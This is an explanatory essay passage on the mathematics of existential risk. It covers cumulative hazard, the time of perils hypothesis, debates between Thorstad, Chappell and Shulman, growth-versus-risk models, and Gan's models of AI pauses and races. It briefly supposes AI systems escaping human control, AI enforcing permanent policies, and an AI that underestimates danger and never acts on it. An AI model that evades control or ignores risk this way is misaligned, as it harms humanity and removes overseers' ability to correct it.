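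The 1/*t* column also describes a constant hazard of unknown size, if its average is 0.1% and the uncertainty has the exponential shape used earlier. The expected hazard falls as 1/*t* as survival continues, even though the real hazard never changes. This uncertainty makes very long survival much more likely than a known hazard of 0.1% would, but the probability of survival still falls toward zero.

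An exponential fall must also be quick to give a good chance of lasting survival. If a hazard of 0.1% a year halves every century, the chance of lasting forever is 87%. If it halves every 5,000 years, the chance is 0.07%. A hazard that levels off at one in a million a year leaves no chance of lasting forever, because it adds 1 to the cumulative risk every million years, without limit.

Humanity can survive transition risks indefinitely only if their sum stays finite. If the first transition carried a 5% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving all of them. If the risks were instead 5% divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit, and one of the transitions would eventually be fatal.

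### What a billion years would require

Even a long but finite future requires very low risk. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, its cumulative risk over that time must not exceed ln 2, about 0.69. The average risk must then be below about 7 in 100 million per century. Ord's estimate of one in six is more than two million times that limit. His estimate for natural risk alone, about 1 in 10,000 per century, is more than 1,400 times the limit, so humanity would also have to become much better at surviving asteroids and volcanoes.

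Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses a similar calculation to criticize a well-known argument by Bostrom. If a billion people could live on the earth for a billion years, the future would hold 10¹⁶ lives, so Bostrom reasoned that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that the risk in this argument must be the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of only about 1.8 in a million per century. (The paper gives 1.6, but its formula gives 1.8.) That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many people who make such arguments assign to this century. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk can therefore require a very large reduction in the risk per century, mostly in centuries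 that nobody alive today can influence.

Bostrom's figure would still be about right if later centuries were almost free of risk, because surviving this century would then secure the whole future.

### The time of perils

Many people who think the present risk is high expect that kind of change. Their view is known as the time of perils hypothesis, after Sagan's phrase. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during the "hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. Ord's hope that humanity will gain the wisdom to manage its power leads to the same expectation.

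Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risks, gave more specific reasons in September 2022. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes his view that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, if civilization survives, for seven reasons:

1. Wealth and technology will protect people completely from natural disasters.
2. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization, in use everywhere, will stop dangerous diseases.
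3. Advanced technology will let neutral countries withstand a nuclear winter.
4. Cheap local production will keep supply chains small, so that industry can regrow after a disruption.
5. Settlements in space will outlast disasters confined to one place.
6. AI that shares human aims will block AI that does not.
7. Technology will make policies stable. The same AI systems could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, for example.

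The second reason counters the attacker's advantage of choosing the disease, since a barrier that stops all microbes works whichever one the attacker picks. The fourth would make the world no longer fragile in Manheim's sense. But each of the first five makes only particular disasters more survivable, and would probably leave some risk. If together they cut Ord's one-in-six risk per century by a factor of a thousand, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 400,000 years. That is longer than our species has existed, but a tiny fraction of a billion years.

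Shulman argues that the risk could then fall to near zero mostly because of stable policies enforced by AI, which could keep it low whatever people later invented. The same stability could make a worldwide tyranny permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) offer a political reason to think the risk could fall. They argue that several leading theories of international relations imply that humanity, if it survives, will probably unite under institutions that settle disputes and reduce military competition between great powers. By Ord's estimate, peace alone would remove only about a tenth of the risk, so most of the fall would have to come from these institutions controlling dangerous technology.

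### Why higher risk can make reducing it less valuable

Thorstad argues that the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority depends on the time of perils hypothesis. *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model that Ord devised. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The expected value of the world is then

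$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now let people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for those that follow, which comes to *v*/*r*. The value of the cut is therefore

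$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

A proportional cut in risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is shorter. Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century, and so is halving a risk of 2%. Removing one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth a twentieth of a century at 20% risk and half a century at 2%.

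These figures rise if future centuries are more valuable, though far more for optimists than for pessimists. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 4.5 centuries like the present one when the risk is 20%, and 49,950 when it is 0.2%. Making the cut permanent helps less than one might expect. If every century has the same value and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

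Thorstad applies this to a real estimate. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion reduced the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models, which assumes that nothing else will end humanity for a million years, gives a cost of $18 to $50. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money also lowers the risk for only one century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. With a total risk of 1% per century, one century of protection costs $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life, so much of the increase comes from pessimism about other dangers.

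### How short the perilous period must be

The picture changes if the risk falls. In *High risk, low reward*, the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level *r*ₗ. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

The first term covers the perilous period and is never worth more than one century. The second covers everything afterwards and can be very large if *r*ₗ is very small. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of a 10% cut when the perilous risk is 20% per century. The last row uses the risk level that would give an even chance of lasting a billion years.

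| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 7 in 100 million | 229,000 | 117,000 | 38,000 | 4,100 | 5.2 |

Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk very low. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

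The last row shows that a large enough drop in risk compensates even for twenty perilous centuries, so the length of the period seems less decisive than the comparison suggests. Thorstad's point about pessimism, that high risk makes reducing it less valuable, holds only if the danger will last a long time. When the period is short, the formula gives the opposite result. With two perilous centuries and a very low later risk, a 10% cut is worth about eight times as much at a risk of 20% as at 2%. The value of a proportional cut rises with the risk until the risk reaches 1/*N*.

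### Thorstad's doubts about a large drop

Pessimists think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive. Later technologies will presumably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning predicts that the risk will rise. Thorstad therefore asks for a positive reason to expect the risk to fall, and finds the usual reasons too weak.

Thorstad thinks the appeal to growing wisdom lacks detail. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a single world government would care about at most twenty times as many people as those countries' governments do. It would therefore have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk, and pessimists need the risk to fall by a far larger factor. But risk need not fall in proportion to a government's motive to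 reduce it. A united world would also avoid arms races, which no present government can end alone, however strong its motive. As for patience, voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

Settling space would protect humanity well against asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up very little of Ord's estimate of total risk. Thorstad thinks a hostile superintelligence in control of the earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars. Distances between stars might give real protection, because a disaster could take years to cross them. But settling many star systems would take millennia, and a perilous period that lasted until then would not be short.

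How much settlements help depends on how independent their risks are. Suppose the number of inhabited worlds doubles every century, starting with the earth alone, and each world has an independent 10% chance of perishing in any century. The chance of losing all of them is 10% in the first century, 1% in the second, 0.01% in the third and negligible after that. This leaves an 89% chance of lasting forever. If there is also a 0.01% chance per century of a disaster that destroys every world at once, the chance of survival falls below one half after about 580,000 years.

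Thorstad is also unpersuaded by an economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety. But he says in a footnote that he will not address whether AI could end the time of perils, because that raises too many questions for one paper. This leaves out Shulman's sixth and seventh reasons, which do most to explain why a low risk would stay low. Thorstad's wording became more cautious between versions. The working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) calls the hypothesis "probably false", while the later version calls the arguments for it inconclusive.

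### Risks that people face only once

The assumption of a constant risk per century fits nuclear arsenals better than AI. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, credits the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt with the point that some present dangers, such as superintelligence, are transition risks. It may also be impossible to build a superintelligence, and whether it is possible does not change from one century to the next.

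Suppose that humanity must make one dangerous transition, has an even chance of surviving it, and faces no other risk. Its chance of lasting forever is then 50%. If there is a one-in-three chance that the transition comes this century, the risk this century is one in six, the same as Ord's estimate. Repeating that figure every century would wrongly give a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and almost no chance of surviving a hundred.

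This is a good reason not to extend Ord's figure unchanged into the future, since AI makes up more than half of it. But the state risk from engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons remains, and each new technology might bring another transition. Rendall accepts that some risk might persist after superintelligence arrives unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its rivals.

### More realistic patterns of risk

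In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends Ord's model by counting in years instead of centuries. This version allows for actions whose effects last longer or shorter than a century, and for more than one perilous period. In one example, the risk is 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year for the next 9,900 years. Halving the risk for the first five years adds about 28.6 years to humanity's expected future.

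The table shows the value, in years of the world as it is now, of cutting the risk by a ten-thousandth of its size for five years.

| Pattern of risk | Value per year stays constant | Value grows with the square of time | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| One perilous period | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 |
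| Exponential fall | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 |

Adding a second perilous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the hypothesis can still hold if high risk returns a few times. It would fail if equally dangerous periods recurred forever, because the cumulative risk would then grow without limit. The exponential fall is hardly better than constant risk here, presumably because the decline Muñoz Morán chose is too slow to make long-term survival much more likely.

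The value of cutting risk depends far more on assumptions about how value grows than on the number of perilous periods. With one perilous period, the cut is worth about six million times as much if value grows cubically as it is if value stays constant. Cubic growth would require something like continuous expansion through space in every direction, and Thorstad notes that it would have to begin soon to make much difference to a pessimist.

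The value of reducing the risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts. Assuming one perilous period and constant value, extending the effect from five years to fifty makes the reduction ten times as valuable. Extending it from fifty years to 2,000 multiplies its value by only about three and a half, because most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most actions last more than fifty years.

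### Whether a small chance of lasting safety is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks Thorstad sets the standard of proof too high. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), he argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. On that view, the hypothesis can matter greatly even if it is unlikely to be true.

Chappell's reply works only if the 1% chance is of a huge and lasting drop in risk, which is a much stronger claim than that the risk will fall. In the earlier table, a 10% cut is worth about 2,290 centuries on average if there is a 1% chance that two perilous centuries will be followed by the billion-year level of risk, even if the cut is worth nothing otherwise. If the 1% chance is instead that the later risk will be 0.1% per century, the cut adds only 0.16 of a century.

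Thorstad answered in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The strong version of the hypothesis combines four claims: that the risk is now 10% to 20% per century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall at least 10,000-fold, and that it will then stay low without exception for at least a million years. He sees no obvious reason to give the combination a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. He argues that anyone can invent a future with vast stakes, such as one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and that most such futures deserve almost no credence. He adds that when an argument relies on small probabilities at several steps, they must be multiplied, and the product can be small enough to offset even an astronomical value.

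Chappell responded that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that a paper that found the arguments only inconclusive had not shown the probability to be negligible. He is right about the paper. Thorstad is right that a probability needs support, but Shulman's list offers some. The four claims are also not independent, because a system powerful enough to cut the risk 10,000-fold is more likely to last than most human institutions. The dispute is hard to settle without a view on whether advanced AI would provide such a system, which Thorstad's paper leaves aside.

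A small chance of reaching lasting safety raises the value of reducing risk much more than it improves humanity's prospects. Rendall puts the chance that something will ensure long-term survival at 5% or 10%, and regards half a percent as clearly too low. Even a 5% or 10% chance leaves eventual catastrophe 90% to 95% likely. Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a lasting safe state, which would make eventual catastrophe less likely than not. Someone who accepts Chappell's argument could, without contradiction, devote a career to reducing existential risk while expecting humanity to perish.

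## Whether faster technological progress raises or lowers total risk

If humanity can reach lasting safety, the total risk depends on how quickly it gets there. Slower progress gives people more time to prepare for each new danger, but it also exposes them to existing dangers for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the second effect usually outweighs the first, so faster progress tends to lower the total risk.

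### Time spent at each level

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the world's level of technology, *A*. Each level includes protective inventions as well as dangerous ones. The world passes through every level in order, and only the speed varies. Cumulative risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

$$\int_0^\infty h(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{h(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

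Here *A*₀ is the present level and *Ȧ* is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so roughly halves the risk incurred there. At a stage with a hazard of 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18% if the world spends a century there and 9.5% if it spends fifty years.

In this model, a temporary acceleration either improves the chance of lasting survival or leaves it at zero. The yearly risk would start to rise sooner, which might make the acceleration seem a mistake to people living through it, but the risk would also start to fall sooner. If technology never becomes safe enough for cumulative risk to stay finite, catastrophe is certain at either speed.

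This result is narrower than it sounds, because people in a civilization that is bound to perish may still care whether it has 500 years left or 50,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can shorten a civilization's life expectancy where lasting survival is impossible.

A permanent halt to technological progress fixes the hazard at its current level, and any level above zero is eventually fatal. Returning to older technology would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower. People would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions, one standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

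Other things still change when a single technology is halted. The online post *safe stasis fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying reactors meant burning more coal.

### Why a richer world might be safer

Nothing so far explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their fuller model, *A* is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and *x* is the share of it they keep. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky production. The hazard rate is

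$$h=\bar h\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where *h̄* is a constant. The exponent *α* sets how fast the hazard grows with technology if *x* stays the same, and *β* sets how strongly it responds to sacrifice. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share that people keep cuts it to a quarter.

Lasting survival requires *β* to be larger than *α*. Actual consumption is *C* = *Ax*, so the hazard can also be written as

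$$h=\bar h\,\frac{C^{\beta}}{A^{\beta-\alpha}}$$

If *β* is larger, people could reduce the hazard by holding their consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If it is smaller, even that would not be enough, and people could keep the hazard down only by becoming ever poorer.

The other condition concerns what people want. The number *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. At *γ* = 1.5, each doubling adds about 30% less than the one before, and total satisfaction approaches a ceiling. Someone near that ceiling has little to gain from more consumption and a great deal to lose by dying. A planner who balances the two will choose a hazard of

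$$h=\frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}$$

where *v* is the value of civilization's future. When *γ* is above 1, *v* levels off, so the hazard falls as consumption rises. At *γ* = 1.5, quadrupling consumption halves it.

| *γ* | Satisfaction from each further doubling of consumption | Hazard in the long run | Lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Grows | Levels off above zero | Impossible |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Falls as 1/*t*, which is too slow | Impossible |
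| Above 1 | Shrinks | Falls exponentially | Possible |

The planner needs no special concern for distant generations, and in the main example discounts the future by 2% a year. Early on, people are poor enough that the planner accepts every new technology, and the hazard rises. Later the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. This rise and fall offers an economic explanation for the time of perils. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

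There is some evidence that rich societies give more priority to safety. Clancy notes that a rising share of research spending goes to health, and that American firms' spending on complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of that spending protects the people who pay for it. Preventing an existential catastrophe protects everyone, including people who pay nothing, so the same societies may spend much less on it.

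### The illustration

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with *α* = 1, *β* = 2, *γ* = 1.5 and technology that grows by 2% a year. They start it in 1949 and set the constant so that the hazard in the 75th year, roughly the present, is about 0.1% a year, a figure they took from the *Stern Review* on climate change. In this example, the hazard peaks around the hundredth year at a little under 0.2% and eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%.

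More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, because risk declines so slowly. By the model's formulas, people a century after the peak would be giving up at least 70% of their potential consumption to reduce risk, though they would still consume about twice as much as at the peak. For comparison, Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real sacrifice because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but the gap is still very large.

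They then suppose that technology leaps ahead by ten years overnight. The world skips a decade of risk, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raises the chance of lasting survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the hazard by only 2.6% at every date would have the same effect, and cutting it by 10% would raise the chance of survival by almost three percentage points.

In the same example, if technology stopped today and the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, people would be safer for at least the next century than in the growing world, where the hazard would still be rising. But their chance of survival would fall to 65% after about 430 years and keep falling towards zero. Someone who cared only about their grandchildren could reasonably prefer the halt, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in a 2025 presentation that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

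Progress that continues but slows too much would also be fatal. With the illustration's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for the cumulative risk to stay finite. Exponential growth is easily fast enough, but it is a strong assumption over thousands of years.

### When protection does not keep up

All of this assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology gets steadily more dangerous while safety improves on a schedule that faster research can't change. For example, suppose the hazard starts at 10% per century, technology multiplies it by the square root of (1 + *t*) after *t* centuries, and safety measures divide it by (1 + *t*)². The chance of lasting survival is then 82%. If technology instead multiplies the hazard by (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the chance is zero,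 because the hazard still falls every century but too slowly.

The effect of faster progress on total risk depends heavily on whether safety improves with technology or with time. Vaccines and sensors probably improve with technology. Treaties, inspectorates and professional habits may depend more on time, since governments can take decades to learn how to regulate something, however fast it arrives. Where safety depends on time, faster progress means more years of weak control over more powerful inventions.

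The planner is also an idealisation, because it weighs costs and benefits for everybody, which no government does. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that real policy on these risks falls far short even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. In a rough calculation with the illustration's numbers, the world is divided into twenty equal countries, each of which decides its own safety measures and counts only the benefit to its own people, a twentieth of the total. The hazard then peaks about a century later, at more than 1% a year, and the chance of lasting survival drops from 65% to a few percent.

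Faster growth would still help those twenty countries because their policies, though bad, respond to wealth. But an agreement between them would help far more than any plausible increase in growth.

Companies may respond to the risk less well than countries. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. There may also be no human planner left to respond to the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if people fixed a powerful AI's values before realising that growth was raising the risk, the AI might underestimate the danger and never act on it.

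Aschenbrenner was more guarded in the original 2019 draft, warning that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

### Risk from inventing rather than having

The argument so far concerns state risk. In 2016, the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of transition risk that he compared to Russian roulette, in which each new technology is another pull of the trigger. Developing technologies faster doesn't change the total risk in this model, because each one carries the same risk whenever it arrives. Only stopping limits the risk, and if *γ* is above 1, Jones's planner eventually stops because more wealth is no longer worth the risk of another technology.

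Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2024. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, please!, summarises his paper as saying that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but that people might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer. A longer life is worth having even to someone who can already consume all they want.

Speed does matter if running several experiments at once is more or less dangerous than running them in turn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly transition risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. In Jones's case, *ζ* = 1, speed has no effect on total transition risk. Faster progress lowers the total if *ζ* is below 1 and raises it if *ζ* is above 1. *ζ* may be above 1 because running experiments in turn lets people learn from each one before they start the next.

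The table assumes a state risk of 0.1% a year and, at normal speed, a transition risk of another 0.1% a year. Each figure is the total of both risks over one normal year's worth of progress.

| Speed of progress | Transition risk proportional to speed (*ζ* = 1) | Proportional to speed squared (*ζ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| Normal | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Double | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| Four times | 0.125% | 0.425% |

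In the last column, risk is lowest at a certain speed of progress, and going faster or slower adds risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in a December 2025 revision of their paper that this speed is typically above zero and may easily be high.

This result does not rule out slowing down, since a best speed above zero may still be slower than the present one. Some readers have nonetheless taken it as a case against slowing down at all. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the passage about a best speed and concludes that risk has to be "outrun". Faster, please! ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from strict regulation arriving sooner.

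Good policy also makes faster progress safer in their model of transition risk. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, faster progress lowers total risk unless *ζ* exceeds 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), which is 5 with the illustration's values of *β* and *γ*. This result relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at no extra cost, such as wastewater monitoring, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. The threshold is still 1 before the planner begins to give up consumption, and the illustration places the present day in that earlier period.

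### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy asks the same question about a single danger. In his model, science makes people richer and healthier, but at some point it also enables many more people to engineer viruses, and the yearly risk jumps. Faster science brings both the benefits and the danger sooner. His preferred estimate, which leaves the danger aside, is that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

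If engineered pandemics could kill many people but never end civilization, faster science would be worthwhile as long as the extra deaths from them stayed below about 0.15% of the population a year, or about 12 million people today. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts from the 2022 tournament both imply far fewer deaths, although the experts' figure is about 20 times the superforecasters'.

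Including the risk of extinction changes the answer. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. In one version of the model, the experts' figures make faster science a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare, as almost everyone who thinks about the long term does. If the threshold scales inversely with the risk, the superforecasters' figures would raise it to roughly 14,000 years.

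Even 14,000 years is small by the standards of the previous section. A 10% chance of another million years at the present level of welfare is worth 100,000 years, and at that value even the superforecasters' figures would probably count against faster science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament's short-term results give little reason to trust either group more on extinction, so the model is mainly useful for identifying which disagreement matters.

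In Clancy's main model, faster science that starts the dangerous period a year early adds a year of danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, it also ends the period sooner. This difference explains most of the conflict between their results. Clancy also considers the possibility of an earlier end, and agrees that there is a case for hurrying through the period if science eventually makes biology safer. But he says this case could fail if the defences come from AI companies, whose work hardly depends on public funding for science. Better-funded biology would then bring the weapons forward but not the defences.

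### What a pause in AI would do

While a pause in AI development lasts, it stops the transition risk from building more capable systems. The state risk from existing systems continues, and so do the risks from nuclear weapons and pathogens, which safe AI might have reduced.

Suppose building advanced AI carries a one-off risk of 10%, and that success would end all other existential risk. If the other risks come to 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk to below 9.1%. If they come to 1% a year, the pause has to cut the AI risk to about 0.5%. People who think AI is by far the largest danger therefore have good reason to favour a pause that makes AI even slightly safer, while people who think the world is already very dangerous have much less reason to.

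The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a more detailed model. It follows an AI company from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where AI beats top human experts at nearly everything. The company divides its compute (chips and data centres) between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. Most of the model's numbers are assumptions or follow from assumptions.

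| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 18 months from start to finish at full speed | Judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed | Judgment of the same group |
| 40% chance under strict safety rules | Judgment of the same group, which Gan treats as the result of a 12-month pause at the start |
| Half the risk is state risk and half transition risk | Gan's assumption |
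| Compute doubles every six months | Gan's assumption |
| A month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of later risk | Calculated so that the pause gives 40% |

Gan therefore built the fall from 75% to 40% into the model, and it is not evidence that pauses work. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5% to 10%, far below 75%.

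The model is more useful for showing when a pause helps. If the company afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, a short pause lowers cumulative risk, per month, by

$$mR-w$$

where *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *R* is the cumulative risk still ahead, and *w* is the monthly state risk from the system the company already has. At the start, *R* is large and *w* is tiny, so waiting pays. By about month 16 it no longer does, because the existing system is dangerous in itself and little risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15% if the company moves its research compute into safety. The best date can be later if more capable systems make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date.

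If safety research achieved nothing and compute stopped growing, such a pause would only add state risk. But if compute kept growing, Gan finds that a year's pause at the start could lower the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the company would restart with far more chips and move quickly through the most dangerous levels. This result depends on transition risk being proportional to speed, as in Jones's model. If moving faster makes each step more dangerous, the extra chips could make the pause harmful.

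In Gan's model, a long pause in AI need not be fatal in the way that general stagnation is, because safety research during a pause at the start keeps lowering the state risk from existing systems. Even an endless pause would add only about 2.7% to the chance of losing control in the model. This result assumes that each month of research is as productive as the last, which is hard to believe over decades of studying the same system.

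A company can also become safer without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a company that moves compute from customers to safety research without changing the pace of AI development. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These results rest on the same assumptions about how well safety research works.

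### Pauses between rivals

A country that pauses alone may lose its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a rival six months behind the leader that would need a year to catch up if the leader paused.

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

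These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AIs, perhaps by using its own AI to intervene against the other's. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes, the last figure is 79%, because the rival takes much longer and does less safety research. A two-year pause therefore removes most of the risk under the first assumption but hardly any under the second.

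Rules that slow only one country can raise the total risk. A cap on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but with the rival still racing, it raises the overall chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end of the race, when both countries' systems are most dangerous, so that period lasts longer.

An agreement also becomes harder to keep over time. Chips accumulate during the pause, so a country that cheated later could advance faster. The rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years, which leaves less time to detect cheating and respond. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

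Gan chose the monitoring cost and the value each government places on winning, and says no evidence guides the second choice. The main example also uses milder risks than the 75% scenario. Under that scenario's risks, the agreement holds only from about the sixth month to the tenth, because before then a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the rival cheating. If the risk at full speed is 25%, avoiding a race is worth less to both governments, and the agreement lasts only a few days.

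## Bostrom's vulnerable world and the case for surveillance

In Gan's model, an agreement to pause AI lasts only as long as each country can catch the other cheating, because no higher authority can enforce it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether gaps like this in the world's institutions could be fatal once someone invents something dangerous enough.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back, which restates premise 2. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

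### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is a history in which one fact of physics is different and nuclear bombs are easy to make. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. In Bostrom's version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

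Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, and each explanation would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently.

Once the method became public, governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. A few would build bombs, out of hatred, for extortion or to see what happened. In the optimistic version, many cities would burn, and the survivors would live without electricity or glass under constant police raids. In the pessimistic version, states would break up in nuclear civil wars that lasted until nobody could build a bomb. Even then, people would remember the method, and the danger would return when they relearned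 how to make glass and electricity.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Energy is therefore not the obstacle to making such an explosion, and people had to learn a good deal of physics to find out what the obstacle is. Expert intuition was a poor guide. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

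### The hypothesis and its terms

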